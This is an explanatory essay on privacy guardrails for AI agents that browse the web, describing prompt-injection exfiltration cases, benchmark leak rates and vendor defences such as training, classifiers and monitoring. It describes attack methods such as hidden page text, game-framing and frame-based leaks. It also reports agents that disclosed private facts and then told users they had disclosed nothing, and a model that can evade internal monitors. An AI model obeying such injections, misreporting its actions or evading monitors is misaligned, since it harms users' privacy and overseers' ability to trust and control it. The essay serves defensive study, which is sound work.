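# Guardrails for AI agents that browse the web with access to personal data

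## How a web agent comes to hold personal data and how it can leak

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity have all released one, either as a full browser or as an extension to an existing browser. The agent usually works inside its user's own accounts, so it can read mail, addresses, payment details and messages. In the same session, it also reads pages that strangers wrote. Security researchers call it exfiltration when private data reaches someone who should not have it. A guardrail is any measure, inside or outside the model, that limits what an agent reads, does or discloses.

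Suppose a user, Maya, wants to return something she bought online. She asks her agent to find the order number in her webmail and fill in the shop's return form. Her mailbox also holds a one-time login code, and her shop account holds her home address. One customer review on the shop's page contains planted instructions for any agent that reads it to post its user's private details in the shop's public question box. Even this routine errand gives the agent private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out, all in one session. Some security researchers would forbid that combination altogether.

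### The agent's loop

The model never touches the browser. Ordinary software around it, the harness, shows it pages and carries out the actions it chooses. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, sets out the cycle. For Maya's errand it runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model Maya's request, along with a list of actions it may choose from: open an address, read the page, click, type and so on.
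2. The model replies with an action, in this case to open the webmail site.
3. The harness performs the action in a real browser and sends back the result.
4. The model reads the result and picks the next action. It searches the mailbox for the shop's name, opens the confirmation message, goes to the shop, reads the return form and types in the order number.
5. The cycle of action and result continues until the model replies with ordinary text, which Maya sees as the answer.

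The harness can show the model a page as an accessibility tree, an outline of the links, buttons and text boxes that browsers also supply to screen readers. The harness tags each item with a reference, and the model replies with something like "click item 2". The harness can also send the page's plain text or a screenshot. With a screenshot, the model gives the pixel coordinates of a point. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a screenshot-based version, with the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse", and Google's *Computer use* documents the same cycle.

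An agent can read parts of a page that its user doesn't see. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026, and all seven read text outside the visible part of the page. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page's code hid from view. Maya's agent might therefore read the planted review even if it is far below where she stops scrolling.

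The loop also keeps data from earlier steps. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a companion guide for whole desktops, the program adds every reply and result to a running list and sends the whole list back to the model at the next step. That list is the context, meaning everything the model can currently read. When Maya's agent arrives at the shop, the contents of her mailbox are still in its context.

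A model can also return several actions in one reply, such as clicking in a box, typing and pressing Enter. The same guide warns developers who want a person to confirm important steps that they must check before each action, because a single reply can complete a multistep action. An agent that obeyed the planted review could open the question box, fill it in and post before anyone could look.

### Where the personal data comes from

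A web agent gets most of its personal data from the user's logged-in accounts. A browser holds the cookies that keep its user signed in to a bank, a clinic or a mailbox, and an agent built into the browser gets the same access (Trail of Bits, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, all seven agents saw pages as personalised for the signed-in user, though ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode needed a setting switched on first.

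Form fields are a less obvious source of personal data. Four of the seven products could report what a user had typed into a text box. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could even read a password field, where the screen shows only dots. Other open tabs are also a source. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge read several tabs from different sites without asking, while Brave's, Google's and Anthropic's agents did so only when the user shared the tabs.

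Some agents can reach private data without opening a web page. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which fetch things such as files, and execution tools, which change things, for example by sending an email. A user who connects a mailbox or document store through such tools gives the agent direct access to its contents. The survey also treats memory as a separate risk, since an agent that keeps notes between sessions can disclose them in a setting where the user has forgotten they exist. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw a harmless case of this near the end of their experiments, when they asked Perplexity's Comet which animals their fictional user Alice liked. It listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages they had visited.

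An agent can also hold personal data from pages it visited earlier in the same session. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that carrying information forward is part of how these systems work. The research agent WebVoyager, for example, keeps only its recent screenshots but the complete history of its own thoughts and actions, so what it wrote about a page can stay in the context after the page itself has dropped out.

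An agent therefore picks up much more data than its task requires. Maya's agent needs one order number. To find it, the agent opens an inbox, which shows the subject line and opening words of each email. Login codes often appear there in full, so the agent can obtain one without anyone having decided to share it.

One remedy is to give the agent its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announces a setup in which the agent sees nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to share it. This keeps Maya's bank account out of the agent's reach, but it does little to protect her mailbox and shop account, because the agent must be signed in to both to do the errand.

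### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text placed in content the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It appears in untrusted content, meaning content that someone other than the user or a trusted site operator may have written. Even an honest site can contain such content. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), by a member of Google's Chrome security team, lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, along with malicious sites and third-party frames.

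The weakness comes from how a language model takes in text. The developer's rules, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier notes all reach it as one long sequence, with special markers labelling the source of each part. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that comes back from a tool, such as a web page (summarised in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, 2026). But the markers are only more text in the same sequence, and the ranking is only a tendency the model learned in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, even when its label gives a different source.

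Prompt injection can be compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input in a separate slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no such slot and that prompt injection may never be completely preventable. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Maya's agent fits this description because it can open her mail and the reviewer cannot.

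The agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page, because it has to follow some and refuse the rest. To fill in the return form, it has to follow the form's labels, and if the shop asks customers to choose a reason before they continue, it has to choose one.

Injections don't always work. Anthropic trains its models to resist them and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but acknowledges in its browser guide that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with the user's. In a deliberately naive test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent to do what a page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini in Chrome refused. The researchers caution that a more sophisticated attempt might have succeeded with those three.

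Something close to Maya's case has already happened in a demonstration. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a weakness in Perplexity's browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page on which a stranger's comment contained hidden instructions. The agent looked up the user's email address, read a one-time code in the user's webmail and published both in a reply to the comment. The user did nothing after the first click. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave later reported that it was incomplete.

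### Origins, and why the browser's own rule does not help

Browsers have long had a defence against one site helping itself to another site's data. It depends on the idea of an origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page $w$ as

$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w))$$

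Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. Pages on the same host have different origins if one uses http and the other https, or if one uses port 80 and the other port 8080. Adding or dropping the "www" changes the host, and therefore the origin.

Under the same-origin policy, a browser lets a script on page $w_k$ read data that belongs to page $w_s$ only if the two pages have the same origin, i.e. $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. If Maya has her bank open in one tab and a hostile site in the next, the hostile site's scripts cannot read her balance or steal the cookie that keeps her signed in. This rule is largely why people can visit unfamiliar sites without much worry.

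The rule does not cover a person who copies a line from one tab and pastes it into another. Wang and colleagues call that a manual flow, meaning one that the user performs and knows about. In an automated flow, software moves the data without the user's involvement, and the policy exists to control flows of this kind. An agent falls between the two. The harness reads Maya's webmail with the browser's own access and puts the text into the context. Some steps later, it types part of that text into a page at the shop, using clicks and keystrokes like hers. No script from the shop reaches into her mailbox, so the browser finds nothing to block. The data has still moved from one origin to another, and Maya may not have approved the transfer or even known about it.

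Wang and colleagues distinguish passive violations, which happen without an attacker, from proactive ones. In their example of a passive violation, a user asks the agent to summarise a page that displays a second site inside a frame and to write the summary into a text box on the page. The summary includes private material from the frame. In a proactive violation, an attacker plants text on the destination page that gets the agent to do what a forbidden script would have done. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that if a browser's agent reads across origins and can be manipulated into moving data, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the model resists injection, regardless of decades of hardening in the underlying browser.

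It would be simple to forbid agents from carrying anything between origins, and it would make them useless for a great many tasks. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, take as their ordinary case a user who wants to email someone a summary of a news article, which involves reading one site and writing in another. Parker mentions collecting ingredients on a recipe site and filling a shopping cart elsewhere. Maya's errand is of this type as well. Three pieces of her data could move, assuming that the shop serves its account pages, return form and question box from one origin:

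| Data | Read from | Written to | Crosses origins? | Did Maya ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Webmail | Return form | Yes | Yes |
| Login code | Webmail | Public question box | Yes | No |
| Home address | Shop account | Public question box | No | No |

A check that only compared origins would block the order number, even though the shop issued it, and would allow the address. The shop already knows where Maya lives, but posting her address in the question box is harmful because other customers can read it there.

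### The ways out

An agent can leak data through any action that reaches another party. Under OpenAI's guide for developers, typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmission, even if the agent never submits the form. This rule is sensible because scripts on a page can read a field as it is being filled in. More familiar routes are submitted forms, private messages, file uploads, public posts and changes to a document's sharing settings. The guide's list of sensitive data includes contact details, medical and financial information, precise location and one-time codes, so it covers both items that the planted review could extract from Maya's accounts.

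Data can also leak less visibly, through web addresses. To load a page, a browser sends the site the page's full address, and sites commonly keep those addresses in their logs. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address containing private data, the attacker can read the data in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the request can happen in the background, when the software loads an embedded image or previews a link, so the chat may not show it.

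OpenAI's agents load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. OpenAI also considered allowing only well-known sites, but found this too weak because many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses. An address containing Maya's login code would fail the crawler test, because no crawler could have seen it. When an address is unverified, the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning. OpenAI says the check covers leaks through the address itself and does not make the page's content trustworthy. The check would not prevent the question box leak either, because the shop's page has an ordinary public address and the agent leaks the data by typing it into the box.

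An agent can also leak personal data through the options it chooses. Shahriar and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and not to share personal details with other sites. Later in the session, the agent registers the user for a community event, using a form that lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. If the agent picks the union, the event site's access log reveals the user's membership, even though the agent has typed nothing secret and no one has attacked it. Agents made this sort of choice in most of the test sessions.

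### Two kinds of guardrail

A probabilistic guardrail lowers the chance of a leak. Examples include training a model to resist injections and using a classifier to scan pages for them. Fixed code enforces a deterministic guardrail, whatever the model decides.

Chrome uses both probabilistic and deterministic defenses, and Parker describes them side by side. For the probabilistic ones, Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks, a classifier checks each page for injections, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each action the first one proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the raw page, so a planted review cannot reach it directly. The critic is still a model, though, and can judge wrongly. For the deterministic ones, Chrome compares each destination with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks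 the user before the agent goes there. It also restricts addresses that the model composes to known public ones, much as OpenAI does. The model has no direct access to stored passwords, so an injection cannot make it reveal them from the password manager.

David C wants designers to put more effort into deterministic guardrails. He argues that they should constrain what the system can do, not only try to keep malicious content away from the model, because a model is inherently confusable and an attacker can coerce it into using any tool it has. He also warns against filters that block known wordings, because an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways. Roesner and Kohlbrenner agree that models cannot give the guarantees that a system's architecture can. This seems right, but a guarantee covers only the rule as written. The origin check applied to Maya's errand shows how a rule can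 always hold and still protect the wrong thing.

In practice, the two kinds often depend on each other. Chrome's design uses fixed code to limit the agent to a set of origins relevant to the task, and the browser can withhold content from all other origins. But a model, a variant of the critic, decides which new origins are relevant. Even a perfect decision would leave Maya considerably exposed, because her errand needs both the webmail and the shop. The agent would still have access to the login code in her webmail and the public question box on the shop's site.

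## Measured leaks, with and without an attacker

Brave's demonstration showed that a stranger's comment can make an agent publish its user's login code. Several research groups have since measured how many products allow such leaks and how often they occur. Some found that agents gave away private data even on pages that contained no attack.

### What seven browsers allow

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. To learn how each agent treats the same-origin policy, they examined what it reads, whether it acts on a page and at whose request, and what it carries from one tab or chat to the next.

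Most of their test pages contained a few lines about which animals a fictional Alice likes. One page, about cats, had an embedded frame showing a page about horses from a second domain. Sites use such frames for adverts, maps and payment forms. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across origins. Another page had two empty boxes and a line telling any agent to type a word into each.

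The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it even once, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats. The results therefore describe what an agent will sometimes do, and give no rates. A "no" can mean that the software lacks an ability or that the model declined to use it, and the tests could not always tell which. These are the results that matter most for theft:

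| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Uses past chats in a new tab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | With permission | With permission | Yes |
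| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads the private content, can write somewhere the attacker can see, and obeys the attacker's page. Atlas in Agent Mode did all three, and the researchers carried out a full attack only on it. They built a page with a frame from another origin and an instruction to the agent, then asked the agent for a summary. The agent summarised the page and the frame together and typed the result into a text box that automatically submitted its contents to the researchers' server.

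The attack also worked with the instruction inside the frame and the private content on the surrounding page. This version is more realistic, because sites that hold private data generally stop other sites from loading them in a frame. In Maya's case, an advert beside her inbox could collect what the inbox shows.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the attack because they read the frame and could type, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them.

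Claude for Chrome carries an additional risk because it can run its own JavaScript in any page. In one demonstration, it followed an instruction in a frame and rewrote part of the surrounding page, but only after a researcher confirmed the request. The researchers chose permissive settings that let Claude carry out its plans without asking at each step and let Atlas use logged-in accounts. A user with stricter settings would be less exposed than the table suggests.

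The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. On the study's web page, last updated on April 15, 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner also list Anthropic as not having replied, but they list Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied, and leave Perplexity out.

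The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the web page advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

### How often attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, a set of test pages, to measure how often agents move private data between origins. Ten categories of page hold the data: online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, HR portals, shared documents, insurers and pharmacies. Five categories, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, serve as destinations, which makes 50 routes. To avoid using real people's data, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate most of the pages and added some saved copies of real ones.

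In a proactive test, which includes an attacker, the user first gives the agent a task that involves private data on the source page. The user then assigns an ordinary task on the destination page, such as replying to a comment. The comment contains an injected request for the private data. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested data, so the rates exclude partial and paraphrased leaks.

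The researchers tested five agentic browsers, using six models in all. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, BrowserOS is a current open-source browser, and Comet and Atlas are commercial products. The open-source systems ran 100 times on each route. Comet and Atlas ran three times on each route because a person had to operate them.

For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the violation rate depended heavily on the destination. With hand-written injections, it averaged about 20% on the Reddit-style pages and 98% on the Google Forms ones. The route closest to Maya's case, from an email page to a Reddit-style comment thread, had a rate of 28%. An automated search, in which one model repeatedly rewrote the injection and another scored the results, raised the rate on that route to 68%.

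The commercial browsers were tested only on the handwritten injections. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of its 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs per route are too few to compare routes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet refused a plain instruction, but they left open whether it would also refuse better-disguised ones. The totals are high enough to settle that question, since Comet obeyed such instructions most of the time.

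SOPBench favours the attacker, however. The agent already has the private data in its context, and the injection is in the text the agent must work with. On the Google Forms pages, the attacker can control the whole page, and an agent has an ordinary reason to enter personal details in a form. Maya's attacker controls only one review, which her agent might skip on its way to the return form. The high leak rates do not seem to be due to the artificial pages, since BrowserOS still leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs on the saved copies of real pages.

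An agent has less reason to distrust the instructions for its task than to distrust a comment, because following those instructions is its job. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with README files, the setup guides that come with software. They collected 500 real ones and planted instructions in them to send a private file elsewhere. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on software installation. The attack success rate was as high as 85%, counting an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

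In a small experiment with seven trials per condition, the agent uploaded the file in six or seven trials when the instruction was in the guide itself or no more than two links away, but emailed it in only one or two. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky but not uploads, which would mean that the agent's caution depended more on the channel than on the data.

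They also ran four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulation, where the models called a data-leaking function in 46% to 79% of trials. Those figures are not comparable with the 85%, because no data left the machine. Another agent, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the correct command to send it, but its sandbox, a deterministic guardrail, blocked the outgoing traffic.

People did no better at noticing the planted text. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the README files for clarity, and none identified an injected instruction as suspicious. The researchers had not told them to look for attacks, so the result applies to casual reading rather than a security review. The 85% figure also calls for caution because it comes from an older model with access to a terminal and the file system, which web agents usually lack. But web agents do have to follow instructions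 on pages, and a shop's steps for returning a parcel look much like injected instructions.

### Leaks that no attacker planned

SOPBench also tests for passive violations, using a case in which the agent's summary of a page includes private data from an embedded frame. The harness shows the agent the page and the frame together, so the agent summarizes both and enters the summary in a text box that belongs to the outer page. The outer page's operator can then read data that the browser would have blocked the page's scripts from reading.

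This could happen to Maya if the shop's return page displayed a courier's tracking panel in a frame, and the panel showed her work address, which the shop doesn't have. If she asks the agent to summarize the page in the form's comment box, the agent may include the address and reveal to the shop where she works, even though she didn't mention the address and no one tried to obtain it.

The passive violation rate was 100% with all three models and on every route tested. This result covers only BrowserOS, and only pages built around an embedded frame and a request to summarise everything. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the source and destination pages one after the other with no injection. The test shows that the browser has no barrier in this situation, but it is weak evidence of how often users will run into the problem, because most sites with private data do not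 let other sites frame them.

A more common problem is probably an agent that reveals too much while doing its job. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents practise data minimisation, which here means using private information only when the task requires it. Its 246 tasks use working copies of a Reddit-style forum, a shop and GitLab, where programmers share code. In each task the agent receives an instruction and a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixes the facts it needs with private facts it doesn't. In one example, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. The conversation mentioned that one of them would soon be away, and the agent included this in its public comment.

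Leak rates ranged from about 10% of tasks for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent to 46% for one built on GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o at 36%. These models are old, but the pattern across tasks will probably last longer than the rates. Agents leaked most when they had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wishlist. For contact forms, which resemble the comment box on Maya's return form, the figure was 22 of 42. An agent filling in that box could easily take from her inbox a reason for the return that the shop doesn't need to know.

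Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each private fact was acceptable, and concluded that the answers make models look much more careful than they are in action. The table behind this claim seems to list the agents' task-completion scores where their privacy scores should be, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap remains large for GPT-4o, which protected the data in 92% of answers and 64% of tasks, and for GPT-4o mini, at 89% and 54%. It almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and the two Llama models did better in action than in their answers. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, and can make it look either more or less careful than it is.

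AgentDAM looked only at what agents type. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also looked at what agents click, since a site can record clicks, filters and scrolling as easily as text. Its framework draws on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of its setting. In the paper's running example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips and has given the agent access to messages that also mention a divorce. The agent can reveal the divorce directly, by typing it into the search box or clicking on a product category for divorced people, or by implication, for instance by searching for products for single mothers.

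The researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks and ran them on the live Amazon and eBay sites with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. Every configuration overshared. The headline result, that agents overshare five times as much through behaviour as through text, comes from GPT-4o on Amazon in the Browser Use framework. That configuration disclosed irrelevant facts outright 905 times through clicks and other actions and 182 times through typing.

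That ratio does not hold generally. On eBay, the same model and framework disclosed more through typing (58 times) than through behaviour (28 times). Implied disclosures on Amazon also came mostly from text, with 325 cases against 45 from behaviour. When both kinds of disclosure are counted, behaviour on Amazon accounts for less than twice as many as text. The counts also include trivial details, such as a preference for Bluetooth. Still, a guardrail that checks only typed text would miss a large share of what the shop can learn.

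Telling the agent to be careful had mixed effects. In a small trial with 13 fictional users, Roh and colleagues added a line asking the agent not to use irrelevant information, and the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the private facts. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions and worked examples, which cut leak rates to between 6% and 18%, though agents completed somewhat fewer tasks. In the shopping tests, removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better still and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points, but this method requires someone or something to decide in advance which facts are irrelevant.

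SPILLage kept each agent on a single site. AgentTell, the September 2026 benchmark behind the trade union example, tests whether an agent leaks a private fact from one site to another. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent first learns something about the user, such as an occupation, a subscription plan or the name of a bank. It then does an errand on a second site, where it can choose an option that matches one possible value of that fact or a general option that reveals nothing. Any of the options completes the errand. The user has asked the agent to keep personal details private, and the second site logs which option the agent picks.

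An agent might pick the matching option by chance or habit, so Shahriar and colleagues also ran "cold" sessions, in which the agent went straight to the second site without learning anything. Their leakage score subtracts one rate from the other:

$$LS = 100 \times (p_{\text{loaded}} - p_{\text{cold}})$$

Here $p_{\text{loaded}}$ is the share of sessions in which an agent given the fact picks the matching option, and $p_{\text{cold}}$ is the share in which an agent given no facts picks the same option. A score of zero means having the fact made no difference on average.

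The researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that knew the private fact revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. They chose the general option 31.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% in the cold sessions. All six models leaked, with average leakage scores from 53.4 to 65.7.

Scores varied widely with the kind of fact. They were between 73 and 96 for occupations, subscription plans and account settings, and between 3 and 14 for the names of banks, health providers and other services where the user had an account. Agents also leaked more when the first task had required them to use the fact. By then they had usually written it into their notes, and they tended to act on it once it was there.

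In 1,383 sessions the agent had also noted that it must not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of them. After more than a third of all leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal information, so users can't rely on its account of what it shared.

It is less clear how much harm such a leak does. The test sites are simple and artificial, and they make the general option just as useful as the specific one. On a real site, a customer with a premium plan may well want the premium help page and not mind revealing their plan to the site. The 61.1% figure is therefore good evidence that agents fail to apply an explicit instruction to their own clicks, but weaker evidence that users would object to most of those clicks.

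### From test pages to the live web

Commercial products also leaked data in a test that used a real code-hosting site. On June 29, 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack in which a web page persuades an agent that it is playing a game where the normal rules do not apply. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, the last step of the game sent the agent to an address that redirected to the victim's work repository on GitHub, where the agent was already signed in. The agent then copied out login credentials for a server. None of the six agents tested flagged this as a violation of its rules. Android Authority reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) that all six leaked data.

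The six included Atlas, Comet and Claude's browser extension. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI repaired Atlas, while Anthropic tried a fix that reportedly did not work. Perplexity chose to change nothing, and the three smaller companies never replied. The "credentials" were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted. The test showed that all six products can fail but did not measure how often the attack works, and LayerX, which sells browser security, has an interest in finding such failures. Still, Claude for Chrome and Comet both leaked here, although they had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction a few months earlier.

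None of these tests measured how often real users lose data. For leaks that need an attacker, the risk on any one errand is roughly

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{attack met}) \times P(\text{leak} \mid \text{attack met})$$

Laboratory attack rates estimate only the last term, because the researchers put an attack in front of the agent every time. A rate of 66% in SOPBench therefore does not mean that two-thirds of ordinary errands end in a leak. Unplanned disclosure needs no attacker, so its laboratory rate carries over more directly to ordinary use, provided the test tasks resemble what people really ask for. Oversharing may well be the more frequent harm, though it is usually milder than the theft of a login code.

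Scans of the web give some idea of how often agents might meet an attack. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for known injections in a public web archive. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive holds two to three billion crawled pages per month, and Google concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums. Many matches were false alarms from research papers and security articles that discuss injections. The real ones seemed to come mostly from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some were malicious, including commands to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought they were too simple to be likely to succeed.

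Other security teams have found attackers with clearer motives. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reported injections in its own telemetry, including the first it had seen an advertiser use to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. Zscaler documented two live campaigns aimed at AI agents, one of which posed as software documentation to run a payment scam (Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). These cases show that attackers have begun to try injections, but they involve fraud and evasion more than the theft of personal data from users' accounts.

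In the largest count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display. Their purposes included disrupting AI systems, improving someone's reputation, protecting content and detecting bots. Most of the injections came from a few templates.

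Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models. The models complied in at most 8% of cases, and the highest rates came from smaller models that read pages as plain text. These rates are far below those in SOPBench, probably because SOPBench's injections fit the page, the task and the data the agent holds, while most injections on the open web are generic. The low figure covers only attacks published so far, and it could rise quickly if stealing data from agents became profitable.

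One page in 100,000 is also a poor estimate of what an agent will encounter, because agents do not visit pages at random. In both of Zscaler's cases, the attackers had manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. A public crawl also misses much of what an agent reads. Google left social media out of its scan, and no crawler can access private mailboxes. Anyone who knows Maya's email address can put text in her mailbox, and her agent will read at least the subject line while looking for the order number.

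## The view that models can be trained and filtered to resist

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to resist prompt injections and add further checks. The case for this approach starts with the variety of text an agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where an agent might encounter an attack, and treats the range as effectively unlimited. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every text that might appear in a user's inbox or under a product listing. So the model has to learn whose instructions to follow, and the developer adds other safeguards in case it gets this wrong. OpenAI's long-term goal is an agent that people can trust with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware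 colleague.

### Training against attacks

One part of the training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of its instructions. In the training conversations, a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one. A web page ranks below the user, so Maya's agent should treat the planted review as information about the product and ignore any instructions in it. The examples also have to include harmless instructions on pages, because an agent rewarded only for refusing couldn't fill in a form.

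A model that handles ordinary conflicts can still fail against text written to fool it, so developers also train on simulated attacks. For ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI built an attacking model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out what the browser agent would do after reading it. The simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacking model uses to revise the draft, often several times. OpenAI then retrains the agent, prioritising the attacks that still work against it.

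In one attack that this process found, an email in the user's inbox contained the injection. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacking model can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that human testers had missed.

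OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. The scenarios differed from those used to train GPT-Red. This supports the developers' claim that they can find weaknesses before criminals do, particularly because GPT-Red has access to the agent's private reasoning and outsiders do not. It also suggests that an outsider with a similar attacking model might find many weaknesses.

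### Checks around the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety and capability report it published with the model, describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic calls "auto mode". The first, which Anthropic calls a prompt injection probe, inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The second examines each action the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous.

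On Maya's errand, the probe might flag the planted review as soon as the shop's page came back. If the probe missed the review and the model followed its instructions, the second classifier would still check the attempt to post a login code in a public question box. Anthropic's argument for having both is that an attack must defeat each of them to succeed.

These classifiers also have to let innocent instructions through, such as a review that tells readers to order a size up. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also makes the agent stop more often on harmless pages. Plausible false claims are even harder for a classifier to detect because they may contain no instruction. Microsoft supplements its classifier, Prompt Shields, with spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak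 Spots* describes both).

Developers can monitor live use for attacks and misbehaviour. OpenAI searches its own services for techniques that outside attackers have begun to use, reproduces them and trains against them. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does with tools for outside customers, for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. An alert that comes after an agent has made a login code public cannot undo the leak, though it may protect the next user.

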